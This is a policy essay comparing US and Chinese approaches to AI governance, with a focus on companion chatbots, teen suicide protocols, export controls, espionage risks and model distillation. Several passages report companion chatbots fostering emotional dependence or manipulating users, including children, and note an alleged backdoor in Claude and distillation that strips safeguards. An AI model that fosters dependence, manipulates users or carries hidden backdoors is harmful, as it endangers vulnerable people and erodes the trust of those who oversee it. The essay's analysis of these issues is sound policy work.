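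Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, make this comparison more systematically. They assume that international cooperation takes a lot of resources and that many AI issues don't need it. They then look for four reasons for states to cooperate: harm that crosses borders, companies' ability to escape strict rules by moving elsewhere, large differences in governments' capacity to regulate, and a need for compatible systems or rules. Of the nine policy areas they examined, they found strong benefits from international work in five, including model evaluations and incident monitoring, and lower or mixed benefits in four, including data privacy and bias mitigation. In a summary, the Centre for Future Generations, which collaborated on the report, recommends handling those four nationally or with less international involvement.

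User protection is not among the nine areas, but the four tests point fairly clearly toward leaving it to each country. Harm crosses borders when companies export companion apps, talking toys or open models, but otherwise mostly stays within one country. A company gains little by moving its headquarters if the rules apply wherever its users live. (A teenager who fails an age check may try a foreign app instead, but this is a smaller problem than an attacker looking for the model with the weakest safeguards.) The United States and China both have ample capacity to regulate. Smaller countries whose children use American and Chinese products lack it, and an international forum would serve them better than talks between the two powers. Finally, crisis guides in Chinese and English do not have to be compatible.

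The result is less clear for testing. Testing a model in a simulated conversation with a suicidal teenager is a form of evaluation, and Dennis and colleagues list evaluations among the areas where international work is most beneficial. Whether user protection belongs in the talks may therefore depend on whether one considers the harm or the method of testing for it.

Although each country can do this work alone, the two might do it better, or for less money, if they shared it. If clinicians in Boston have already found that a chatbot's replies get worse late in a long conversation, clinicians in Shanghai shouldn't have to spend a year discovering it again. Sharing would save some work, though probably a modest amount, because people express distress differently in English and Chinese and much of the testing would have to happen twice anyway.

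RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives this reply some support. It argues that exchanges on nontechnical subjects carry less risk of helping China's AI industry than technical work does, and that the United States may have more to learn from them. For example, all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting, while American policymakers were still working out how to design such a system. Contact between experts now could also make later cooperation easier.

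RAND's examples of low-risk subjects are already close to the catastrophic-risk agenda. They include incident reporting, risk management frameworks, thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how to run a safety institute. Two governments that want an easy start could choose any of these, and the experts who met to discuss incident reporting would be closer to those needed in an emergency than child psychologists would. This seems a stronger objection to starting with user protection than the claim that the harm is domestic. User protection would still benefit children, but there would be much less diplomatic reason to start with it.

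The scarcity argument also has a limit. Ministers' lack of time is a reason not to give user protection a large place in the official talks, but it is almost no reason to oppose work on it elsewhere, because ministers would not have to do that work. One sentence in a joint statement could encourage regulators, hospitals and companies to compare their methods, and the Treasury would not need to do anything more.

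### Trading safety promises for chips

People who want narrow talks on catastrophic risks also tend to warn against a deal in which the United States would loosen its export controls on advanced AI chips and China would promise to do more about safety. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, says that the United States should reject such a deal now, as it did in 2024. Singer writes that the Chinese delegation in Geneva wanted the export controls lifted, while the Americans had come to discuss extreme risks.

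Sheehan doubts the value of a safety promise made in exchange for chips. Making advanced AI safe takes years of work on a problem that keeps changing, and a government that does it only as a concession will do it badly. If Chinese officials want to discuss only chips, Sheehan thinks the Americans should walk away. MacCarthy and Schonander also want to keep chips out of the talks, but they would limit the United States as well. They argue that it should not use safety talks to hold back Chinese AI, which is the purpose of export controls, because China would have little reason to discuss its models' weaknesses with people who were looking for ways to slow them down.

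Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) gives a different reason. It argues that chips are becoming less of a chokepoint because smuggling is widespread and developers such as DeepSeek have learned to do more with less computing power. The United States would therefore be bargaining with controls that are losing their value. Chatham House recommends adding other controls, for example on who can use powerful models through the cloud, though one could argue that the United States should instead trade the chip controls away while they are still worth something.

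Recent events suggest that agreement on safety does not always require concessions on chips. On November 16, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. The presidents still reached their agreement on military AI, and AsiaOne reported Bessent as saying that competition had nothing to do with it. The agreement was a statement of principle, however, and regular technical work may be easier to disrupt. Xiao Qian thinks the talks would progress more easily if governments avoided new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting. This is a much milder request than asking for chips in return for cooperation on safety, but it still ties the talks to the trade dispute.

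User protection has an advantage here because China would find it hard to trade for concessions. China already has strict rules for companion chatbots, and it would be odd for Washington to offer advanced chips in exchange for them. Beijing might still present cooperation on child safety as a goodwill gesture and expect Washington to delay its next restrictions in return.

### When an easy subject replaces the hard ones

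Another worry is that the two governments would succeed at user protection and then stop. They could issue a joint statement on children and chatbots and say that the dialogue is working, while the talks on biological and cyber risks made no progress. The more pleasant the easy subject is, the more easily they could use it to excuse that lack of progress. Nobody appears to have raised this objection to user protection specifically, but it follows from the case for narrow talks.

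*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that when Trump and Xi agreed on the incident channel in September, Trump also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI. He might well prefer an agreement about teenagers to one about the most advanced models. Xiao considers child protection an easy place for the governments to show goodwill, but also observes that experts have been discussing AI misuse for some time and that the main obstacles to official progress are political. If that's right, practice in comparing crisis guides would not remove those obstacles. More goodwill might, which is presumably what Xiao has in mind, but a government can also accept the goodwill without addressing the obstacles.

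An easier subject can displace harder work, though, only if that work would otherwise have gone ahead. In the two years after Geneva, there were no official talks about children's chatbots or biological weapons, so no easy subject was displacing harder work. The worry is stronger now because the dialogue has work to do on testing and the incident channel, which officials could neglect.

The simplest precaution is to keep the two kinds of work apart. Regulators, clinicians and companies could exchange methods for protecting users on their own schedule, while the governments reported separately on the official dialogue's progress on testing and incidents. Outsiders could then see if user protection was replacing work on catastrophic risks, for example if the governments were publishing statements about children but had not set a date for the next meeting on dangerous models.

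## The case for treating companion chatbots as a security matter

Some American specialists think companion chatbots give security agencies a reason to get involved in user protection. If they are right, it does not make sense to leave that work to regulators, clinicians and companies alone. Leah Siskind and Nidhi Ummettala argue this most directly in FDD's *China Is Treating AI Companions as a National Security Risk* (2026). They write that a companion collects intimate information and can influence a person for months or years, so whoever controls it could manipulate the user. They therefore consider foreign ownership of such a product a security risk, which they think Washington should examine alongside the harm to consumers.

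If companion chatbots are a security matter, user protection is not a neutral basis for US-China cooperation, because the safeguards depend on the same intimate records that create the security risk. A chatbot has to keep some record of last week's conversations to detect that a user sounds more desperate this week. A company could use that record to reach a suicidal teenager in time, but a foreign intelligence service could use it to learn that the teenager's father works on military aircraft, drinks, and is about to lose his house.

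### What an intelligence service could do with a companion

Chip Usher, who spent 32 years at the CIA and now works at the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit, explains the threat in SpyCast's *AI Companions May Be China's Next Recruitment Tool* (2026). A case officer, who recruits and handles spies, gets to know a target, learns what the target wants and fears, and looks for a weakness. A companion chatbot does much of this in ordinary conversation with tens of thousands of people a day. Usher adds that people may tell a machine things they would not tell a therapist, because they assume no human will hear them. Chinese law requires companies to hand over data when the police or intelligence services demand it.

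Scientific American's *Chatbot Honeypot* applied the security worry about companion chatbots to people with access to secrets, after the arrest of Jack Teixeira, the Air National Guardsman accused in 2023 of leaking classified documents on a chat app. Jordan Schneider goes furthest in ChinaTalk's *The US-China AI Companion Race*, which predicts that companions will become the century's most important intelligence battleground. He wants the United States to ban Chinese companies from selling them there immediately. The essay reports that 800,000 people downloaded MiniMax's Talkie in a single month, and that MiniMax earned roughly $70 million in 2024, mostly from the American market. CrushOn.AI, a sexual chat service founded by former ByteDance employees, had 20 million monthly users on its website alone.

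Chinese companies do have the users, but nobody has publicly documented a Chinese intelligence service exploiting them, and Usher presents this as a worry. As evidence that chatbots can change minds, he cites a British government study of about 77,000 people, in which talking to an AI shifted participants' views on political issues. But changing an opinion about healthcare is very different from persuading somebody to commit treason. The evidence on data is also indirect. *Researchers link DeepSeek’s chatbot to Chinese Mobile* (Tau, 2025) reports that security researchers found code on DeepSeek's website that could send some users' login details to a state-owned Chinese telecommunications company barred from operating in the United States. However, DeepSeek is a general chatbot, not a companion chatbot, and the finding concerns login details rather than what users confide.

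A counterintelligence officer could argue that waiting for a documented case means waiting until a recruitment has succeeded. That is a fair reason to act early against a foreign-owned app. But this reasoning also makes the claim that the app is a threat very hard to disprove, and a government could use it to exclude almost any foreign product with a microphone.

### The proposed review

Siskind and Ummettala want the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, to share its findings with the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. The findings would cover how companies handle data, keep users engaged and construct personas. The two agencies could then judge whether a foreign government might exploit the chatbots. Siskind and Ummettala do not ask for an immediate ban.

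Their model is Team Telecom, a group of US agencies that reviews foreign involvement in telecommunications. When foreign investors hold 10 percent or more of a company applying for an international telecommunications license, the Federal Communications Commission typically refers the application to the group, as Taft's *Team Telecom's Laser-Sharp Focus on China* explains. The group then advises the commission. In November 2022, for example, it recommended denying an application to connect a subsea cable to Cuba, because Cuba's state-owned telecommunications company would have controlled the landing station.

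But the developer of a companion app, unlike a cable operator, does not need a license, so there is no application to refer or deny. The FTC's inquiry would not fill this gap, since all seven companies it questioned are American and the FBI will learn little about Talkie from their answers.

The US committee that reviews foreign investment, CFIUS, has also been particularly aggressive towards deals that give Chinese firms access to Americans' personal data, according to Lawfare. In 2019 it pressed a Chinese company to sell the dating app Grindr, which held some users' HIV status. But Grindr was an American business that a Chinese investor had bought, while MiniMax launched Talkie itself. A closer precedent is the 2024 law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or leave the market. The proposal is mostly a plan for sharing information, and Congress would probably have to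 add the power to block a product.

The SCSP's recommendations are blunter. According to a summary in sponsored text in CALÓ News' *What AI Companions Mean for National Security*, they include a ban on companions from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and app-store labels showing where each app was made.

### Distress detection as a tool of surveillance

A second concern is that the technology used to find people in distress can also find people who are angry with the government. Self-harm handling usually starts with a classifier, a program that scores a message or a whole conversation for signs of danger. The same kind of classifier will pick out angry users instead if engineers train it on different examples.

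Sometimes a vulnerable user will also be someone the police consider a security risk. A man who has lost his savings might tell his companion chatbot that he has nothing left to live for and is going to the provincial capital to make officials listen. Both a crisis worker and the local police would want to know about this message. Chinese officials have already misused a protective system against people with a grievance. In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou turned the Covid health codes of more than 1,300 bank depositors red, which restricted their movement as they tried to recover frozen savings. The authorities later punished five officials, so Beijing did not defend the practice, but the system had made it easy.

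The institutions behind the Interim Measures add to the concern. The lead agency is the Cyberspace Administration of China, whose guide for government offices encourages them to use AI for more effective surveillance, among other tasks (translated in CSET's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*). The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, jointly issued the measures. Singer and Sheehan report that TC260, the committee drafting the technical standard for companions, also wrote the tests that companies use to check AI models for illegal content. The December 2025 draft of the measures included duties to protect users and a ban on content that endangers national security, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026). A company may well use the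 same team to monitor for users at risk and for banned content.

Siskind and Ummettala call China's approach consistent with its history of censorship, but do not accuse anyone of using distress detection to catch dissidents. There is no public evidence that this has happened under the measures, which had been in force for less than five months by early December. The draft measures required a human to take over when a user clearly brought up self-harm. Singer and Sheehan cite a warning from Jeremy Daum, a scholar of Chinese law, that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make the crisis worse. Users who suspect that the stranger works for the state have even more reason to stop talking.

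Outside notification also happens in the United States. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools* reports that OpenAI's systems and trained reviewers may alert a linked parent when a user is in acute distress and, in rare cases, the police. But Americans have more recourse against misuse, because they can sue the company and complain to newspapers that the government does not control. That is little comfort in the moment, but it does discourage abuse.

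### Distillation and the companies that would benefit

MiniMax is also involved in the dispute over distillation. Early in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said that Chinese firms including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had distilled their models on a large scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In April the White House took up the complaint in a memo by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. In a passage quoted by ASIS International, a security industry association, Kratsios adds that copying lets foreign companies "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models".

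The September advisory, which the NSA issued with the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, made the accusation more specific. It accused six firms, including MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, of together obtaining billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) through millions of requests to American models. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the agencies accept distillation as a legitimate technique but object to the alleged misuse of accounts and the use of proxies to get around American companies' controls. CyberScoop quotes the advisory as calling these campaigns "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

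China's commerce ministry had already accused Washington of "AI hegemonism" in July, when American officials raised the possibility of sanctions (AsiaOne, *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes*, 2026). It also accused American companies of training their models on Chinese ones (Deccan Chronicle, *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples*, 2026). After the advisory, the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use and promised countermeasures if the United States acted on the charge. Chen and Li complain in the state-run Global Times that the advisory offered no evidence (*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

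The US government's words have so far been harsher than its penalties. In June it held off on blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, although an interagency panel had approved the step, because it wanted to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026). On November 24 the Commerce Department added a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba to its export blacklist over the suspected diversion of AI chips to China, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), not over distillation. No US agency appears to have penalized a Chinese company for distillation.

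American companies' own defenses may have done more. Z.AI missed its planned November release of its next flagship model partly because safeguards against distillation had improved, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

The case for punishing distillation rests partly on safety. Another article on Just Security argues that Chinese laboratories gain capabilities without paying for the computing, engineering and safety work that produced them, and that those capabilities could reach the Chinese military. Applied to user protection, this argument becomes an objection to American clinicians giving their best work on suicidal users to a company that, on this account, has already avoided paying for safety.

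The objection has moral force, but refusing to share would deprive MiniMax of only a little free advice, and users in crisis would get worse answers. On Talkie, some of those users may be American. The Kratsios memo also gives a reason to share, because if copying removes a model's safeguards, the people who talk to the copy are the ones who most need replacements. The accusation does justify caution about giving these companies privileged access to American models, or publicity that helps them sell companions to American families.

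### Chinese suspicion of American safety talk

Chinese officials have their own reason to doubt that safety is neutral. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that Yuyuan Tantian, an account tied to the state broadcaster, has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. In July, Xi called for AI to remain under human control but opposed "overstretching the national security concept". Thorbecke connects the fear to Washington's use of national security to justify blacklists and export controls, a purpose that safety could also serve.

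American officials have done little to calm this fear. Less than two weeks before meeting He Lifeng in New York, Bessent said that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this" (Breitbart, quoted in Chen and Li). George Chen of The Asia Group told Lim and Kok that China sees this zero-sum attitude as the main problem.

The writers who warn about Chinese companion chatbots also give Beijing grounds to fear American ones. The SCSP wants the United States to explore using companions to gather foreign intelligence, and Schneider wants American agencies to invest heavily in AI case agents. A Chinese security official could cite either proposal as a reason to keep American chatbots out. Distrust of American AI already affects business. Xiao Qian writes that Alibaba banned internal use of Anthropic's Claude after a Chinese government database reported an alleged backdoor in it.

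China also presents its companion rules as partly a security measure. Chen (2026) writes in *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*, an article in the official Science and Technology Daily, that they will "safeguard national security and public interests". Siskind and Ummettala probably read too much into this aim when they treat it as a sign that Beijing takes companions more seriously than Washington does. China's 2023 rules for generative AI open with almost the same phrase, which is close to standard wording. The police ministry's role is better evidence, as is a provision that requires a new safety assessment when a service faces a national security risk. Even if most of the duties concern dependence, minors and crises, Chinese regulators may be reluctant to show foreigners how the whole monitoring system works.

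### Which concerns apply to shared methods

The espionage argument depends on who runs the product and holds the conversations. If MiniMax adopted a published American guide on answering suicidal users, Talkie would store the same conversations on the same servers as before, so China would gain no new access to Americans. Withholding the guide would not protect any secrets. Siskind and Ummettala's argument supports restricting foreign-owned apps, and a government could do that while letting clinicians exchange guides.

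Some safeguards might even make a companion less useful to a spy. Measures against emotional dependence, for example, will probably weaken its influence over users, although an intelligence service could secretly turn them off for the few people it targets. The concern does apply to published research on how dependence forms, because a company that learns which replies make users unable to leave could remove those replies or write more of them. But companies that measure engagement every day may already know which replies have this effect.

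US and Chinese researchers would find it hard to share real chatbot conversations. Removing a name does little to hide a user who has described a posting at a small naval base, an affair and a sick child. Both countries also restrict exports of sensitive personal data. A US Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 prohibits or restricts many commercial deals that would give Chinese companies health data on more than 10,000 Americans, even if the seller has anonymized it. Researchers who wanted to compare how chatbots fail could invent conversations instead, though these would be less realistic.

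Sharing methods raises less concern about surveillance than sharing data, because the Chinese state has filtered online speech for decades and would learn little about monitoring from an American list of warning signs. A joint project could still lend credibility to the state's monitoring. If an American hospital publicly approved a Chinese company's detection system, and that system also reported political complaints, the hospital would have endorsed a function it had never seen. The hospital could avoid this by publishing its own guide without certifying any product.

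Distillation matters most when cooperation requires access to a model. A Chinese laboratory that sent thousands of test conversations to an American model and saved the replies would be collecting data that could be used for distillation, even if it only wanted to study self-harm handling. Thousands of replies are a small amount compared with the billions of tokens in the advisory, but an automated defense might block the account anyway. The two sides could avoid this problem by running the tests on their own models and exchanging only the results, though each would have to trust the other's figures.

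These distinctions are clear in principle, but a company lawyer may not want to rely on them. An American developer that met MiniMax to discuss teenage users would be meeting a company that the NSA and the FBI have publicly accused, and a congressional committee might not care that the only document they discussed was already public. Xiao thinks researchers need venues where joining a good-faith technical exchange won't cause political trouble for their institutions or make later travel harder. For work on companion chatbots, that probably means starting with hospitals and universities and leaving the chatbot companies out of the first meetings, even though they know the most about how their products fail.

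## How far Chinese and American rules for minors and users in crisis agree

Even if American and Chinese hospitals agreed completely on how a chatbot should answer a suicidal teenager, the companies they advise would have different legal duties. China has one national rule for companion chatbots, while the United States has several state laws, of which California's are the most developed.

China wrote its rules with knowledge of the American ones. When its internet regulator published the draft in December 2025, Li Qiangzhi of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, wrote an official explanation. According to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, Li cited the lawsuits against Character.AI, the California and New York laws and the FTC's investigations. In July 2026, Xin and colleagues at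 Fudan University published *我们还是理性人吗？* ("Are we still rational people?"), a report on how Americans govern AI companions. It discusses the lawsuits that the families of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine brought against Character.AI and OpenAI respectively. Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT.

### The provisions side by side

Some English commentary on China's rules describes the December draft, which the regulator changed substantially before issuing the final version. The table compares the final text, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services*, with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, which took effect in January 2026.

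| Subject | China's Interim Measures | California's SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| User says they plan suicide | Offer help and contact a guardian or emergency contact | Refer the user to a crisis service |
| Notice that the chatbot is AI | All users | Known minors, and anyone whom the chatbot could mislead |
| Break reminders | After two hours of continuous use, all users | At least every three hours, known minors |
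| Virtual partners and relatives | Banned for under-18s | No ban |
| Parental consent | Under-14s, for other companion services | None |
| Encouraging dependence | Banned for all ages | No rule |
| Training on conversations | Separate consent for sensitive personal data | No rule |
| Check before launch | Security assessment, filed with the provincial regulator | None |
| Political content | Banned | No rule |
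| Penalties | Fines up to 200,000 yuan; closure of the service | Private lawsuits, at least $1,000 per violation |

The two laws also define a companion chatbot differently. China's rules cover services that simulate a person's character and provide continuous emotional interaction. Services for work assistance, question-answering, education and customer service are exempt unless they involve such interaction. California's law covers any system that is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help, along with some video-game characters and voice assistants.

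California's test therefore depends on what the chatbot can do, while China's depends more on what the company offers. This matters because Adam Raine was using a general assistant. A chatbot like ChatGPT fits California's definition fairly clearly. In China, companies have treated their ordinary assistants as outside the rule, although Just Security notes that a writing assistant can become a confidant even if no one designed it to be one. China's broader rules for generative AI would still apply to such an assistant, but the rule's specific duties on suicide might not.

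### What China changed after the draft

The regulator's most important change was to drop the draft's requirement that a human take over when a user brings up suicide. Geopolitechs groups this with several rigid demands that the regulator softened for practical reasons, which is plausible given the potential workload. Doubao, ByteDance's general assistant, had about 345 million monthly users in March 2026. If a service of that size came under the rule and only one user in ten thousand brought up suicide in a month, the company would have to take over about 34,500 conversations, many of them at night.

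The regulator kept the duty to notify a guardian or emergency contact, and may have made it easier to carry out. The draft required companies to collect these contacts from minors and elderly people. The final version seems to call for collecting them from users of any age.

The final version bans virtual partners and relatives for minors, whereas the draft had allowed companionship services with a guardian's consent. But the final version requires parental consent for other companion services only for children under 14, and it drops parents' right to have a child's chat history deleted. Geopolitechs had criticised that right, giving the example of a 16-year-old who had confided in a virtual companion for years and could lose the whole record if a parent sent one email.

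The two-hour reminder also became milder. The draft required a reminder to stop for a while, but the final text requires only a reminder to pay attention to time spent online. It's not entirely clear whether the reminder has to recur. The English translation could mean a single notice, but a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa and the summary in Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) both refer to one every two hours.

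### A 15-year-old at night

Suppose a 15-year-old boy opens a companion app at nine in the evening. At 11:40 he writes that he has decided to end his life that night.

In China, the provider must ask the teenager for his age and a guardian's contact details when he registers, and switch him to a mode for minors once it identifies him as one. The character he talks to can't be a girlfriend or an invented older sister, but it could be a study partner, and he wouldn't need his parents' consent for that because he is over 14. At about 11:00 he should get a reminder of how long he has been using the app.

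At 11:40 the provider must generate soothing replies that encourage him to seek help. Because he has clearly stated an intention to kill himself, it must also intervene, for example by offering assistance, and "promptly" contact his guardian. The rules don't define "promptly" in minutes. A phone call to his mother at 11:42 would surely comply, and an automatic text message might too, even if she was asleep and didn't read it until seven. The provider doesn't have to bring a member of staff into the conversation or call an ambulance, and the rules don't cover what happens if his mother doesn't answer.

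In California, a company can't run a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing suicidal content, and it must publish the details. When the boy writes his message, the company has to show him a notification that refers him to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. This applies to users of every age, so the company must do it even if it doesn't know he is 15. The law sets no deadline for the notification either, but one that responds to a user's words should presumably appear at once.

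SB 243 doesn't require the company to tell his parents or have anyone read the conversation. The boy can dismiss the notification and keep typing. At midnight, if the company knows he is a minor, it has to remind him that he is talking to software and should take a break. Twenty minutes after he announced his plan, that reminder could feel like a rejection. A careful company would reword it, but SB 243 has no exception for a crisis.

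New York's law resembles SB 243 on these points. Just Security describes the law's main duties as detecting suicidal thoughts, referring the user to crisis services and reminding users that they are talking to a computer. Oregon and Washington have passed similar laws, which take effect on January 1, 2027.

California has since moved closer to China on telling parents. On September 10, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, which will require companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). California statutes normally take effect on the January 1 after the governor signs them, so companies probably do not have to comply yet.

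According to an analysis for the California Legislature, an earlier version of the bill required companies to notify a parent within 12 hours, but only if the child's account was linked to the parent's. If those terms survived the later amendments, a company could lawfully wait until 11:40 the next morning to tell the boy's parents, and it wouldn't have to tell them at all if he had never linked his account.

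During the crisis, the Chinese rules would have the provider try to reach an adult who knows the boy, while SB 243 would have it give him the number of a hotline staffed by trained strangers. Clinicians may want both. Unlike a hotline, a parent can sit with him until morning. But a teenager who knows the app will contact his parents may not confide in it, and if he is being hurt at home, the call could put him in more danger. China's rules have no exception for this beyond a general condition that the provider protect users' privacy.

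If the provider broke the rules and the boy died, Chinese regulators could fine it up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000 by Latham & Watkins' conversion). That fine is trivial for a company like ByteDance, but regulators could also close the service, which is a serious penalty. In California, his family could sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees.

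All of this assumes that the chatbot recognises what the boy is telling it, which not every product does reliably. The duties that apply only to minors also depend on the company knowing his age.

### Finding out who is a minor

SB 243's protections for minors apply only when the company "knows" the user is a minor, which gives companies a reason not to ask users their age. Adam's Law removes much of that incentive by requiring companies either to determine every user's age or to apply the protections for minors to everyone (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026).

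Identifying minors seems easier in China, because apps there can require a phone number or national ID number at registration. Yet Just Security reports that children can register with an adult's number. If the boy had used his father's, the provider would have taken him for an adult. It would still have had a duty to intervene, since that duty covers all users, but it would have had to rely on whatever emergency contact the boy had entered.

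Enforcement also looks uneven. When ByteDance closed Doubao users' custom personas, it sent those users to its companion app Maoxiang. Maoxiang's privacy policy, updated on the day the rules took effect, provides only that the app "may" require age verification. Minor mode can start when a user admits to being underage, but otherwise the user or a guardian has to turn it on. The mode is very restrictive once it is on, but a Beijing Daily investigation, cited by Just Security, found only four characters available in it: a physics teacher, an English teacher, a classical Chinese tutor and a homework helper.

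Americans have been more worried about shutting teenagers out of chatbots. When Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025, he vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill on minors and chatbots, because he feared it would amount to a ban on minors using them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) describes AB 1064 as complementary to SB 243. Adam's Law limits teenagers' time with chatbots but lets them keep access, which is partly why OpenAI supported it.

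A shared method of estimating age would be useful in both countries, but they could not easily share the strongest method, which is tying every chatbot account to a government identity number. It would be hard to persuade Americans to accept this even without China's involvement, and harder if it looked like a Chinese idea.

### Emotional dependence

Dependence is where China's rules go furthest beyond American law. The ban on designing a service to create dependence protects adults as well as children. The rules also prohibit providers from catering to users excessively and harming their real relationships, and require them to show a prominent warning to a user who seems overdependent. The Carnegie Endowment saw the draft rules as significantly expanding Chinese AI regulation, from controlling content to preventing psychological harm.

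No comparable American law protects adults, according to Just Security. The gap between Chinese and American rules is smaller for minors. Oregon and Washington will restrict tactics such as reward loops and messages in which a character acts as if the user is abandoning it. Adam's Law makes companies liable for failing to prevent emotional manipulation of children and romantic role-play with them.

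The narrower American approach has a practical advantage because a company can search its product for messages that beg a child not to leave, while detecting "excessive catering" is much harder. Chinese law scholars have criticised the Chinese rules on similar grounds. Dong and Wang's *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* ("Precise regulation of human-like AI interaction services and how to achieve it", 2026) argues that the central concepts need better definitions. It also objects that the rules identify vulnerable groups by a single criterion, and proposes adding the user's mental state. That seems right, since a 30-year-old with severe depression gets the same general protection as everyone else until he shows extreme emotion or states an intention to harm himself.

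China's approach has already distressed some users. In July, ByteDance and Alibaba gave users about ten days' notice before closing custom personas. Some users had modeled theirs on dead relatives or partners, and Just Security found people mourning the personas online. A rule against dependence led the companies to cut off the most dependent users abruptly. Nobody has published evidence on how those users fared, which American regulators would want to know before adopting a similar rule.

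An American law on this model would also face a constitutional challenge. Companies would argue that a chatbot's replies are speech and that the First Amendment stops a state from deciding how agreeable they may be to an adult. In May 2025, the federal judge in the Setzer case declined to hold, at that early stage, that a chatbot's output is protected speech. The case then settled, so no appeals court ruled on the question. Lawmakers usually have more room when they protect children, but civil liberties groups object to such laws too. Lecher reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for rights online, urged Newsom to veto a social media bill because it would cut teenagers off from "essential information and experiences". Newsom signed it on the same day as Adam's Law.

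### Who checks the company, and who sees the conversations

A Chinese provider has to assess its service's safety before launch, after a major technical change, and once the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covers, among other things, how the provider identifies and responds to people in extreme situations. The provider files it with the provincial internet regulator, and app stores have to check for it before listing the app.

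SB 243 has nothing like this and relies on lawsuits after something has gone wrong. Adam's Law brings California closer to the Chinese system because companies will have to assess risks before release (Brinsa, 2026, *California Made Chatbot Safety Auditable*). The late August text of the California Legislature's *SB 1119* also defined a "child safety audit".

California's rules will give the public more information than China's. From July 2027, companies must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred a user to a crisis service and how they detect suicidal thoughts. They must measure those thoughts with evidence-based methods and leave out all personal information, and the office will publish the data. The Chinese rules require provincial regulators to share assessment reports with other government departments but do not require them to publish the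 reports. If China published even the number of times providers contacted guardians, researchers could start comparing the two approaches. They would have to interpret the counts carefully, because a high number can mean either that many users are in danger or that the detector raises too many false alarms.

Both governments can obtain conversations in some circumstances. American police generally need a warrant to demand them from a company. Chinese providers must keep network logs and assist inspections by regulators, including the police ministry. This helps explain why some American analysts see China's rules as partly a security measure. But the rules also bar companies from passing conversations to a third party without the user's consent, unless the law provides otherwise, and require companies to let users delete their history.

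China's final rule on training covers only sensitive personal information, whereas the draft would have required separate consent before a company trained a model on any user conversation. Most Chinese consumer apps had been using conversations by default unless users opted out, and Geopolitechs thought the draft would make this data almost impossible to obtain. A message about suicide probably counts as sensitive, because Chinese law treats health information that way, but much of the chat leading up to it may not. SB 243, California's chatbot law, doesn't regulate training. On this point China protects users' privacy from companies better than SB 243 does, but it gives the state more access.

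Chinese and American rules differ on political content. The first item on China's list of prohibited content, ahead of suicide, is material that endangers national security or undermines the socialist system. China also requires training data to conform to "core socialist values". American lawmakers couldn't adopt either rule, and no American institution would want to endorse them.

### The lack of a federal law

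The federal government represents the United States in the official talks, but it has no national rule on companion chatbots to offer. In 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they test their chatbots' safety as companions, limit harm to children and warn parents. It issued the orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information from companies without accusing them of wrongdoing. Nearly a year later, Just Security wrote that the inquiry had not led to a rule, a settlement or an enforcement action.

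Some members of Congress want to go further than any state. In October 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act, which would require age verification and ban AI companions for minors. The ban would be at least as strict as China's ban on virtual partners and relatives. But in August 2026, Just Security still described American law as a fragmented set of state rules and called for federal rules.

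Others in Washington have tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for a federal law that would override many of them, with an exception for child safety. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and nine months later California passed Adam's Law with only four votes against it in the Assembly. State laws protecting adults are more exposed to a federal override, because the exception doesn't cover them.

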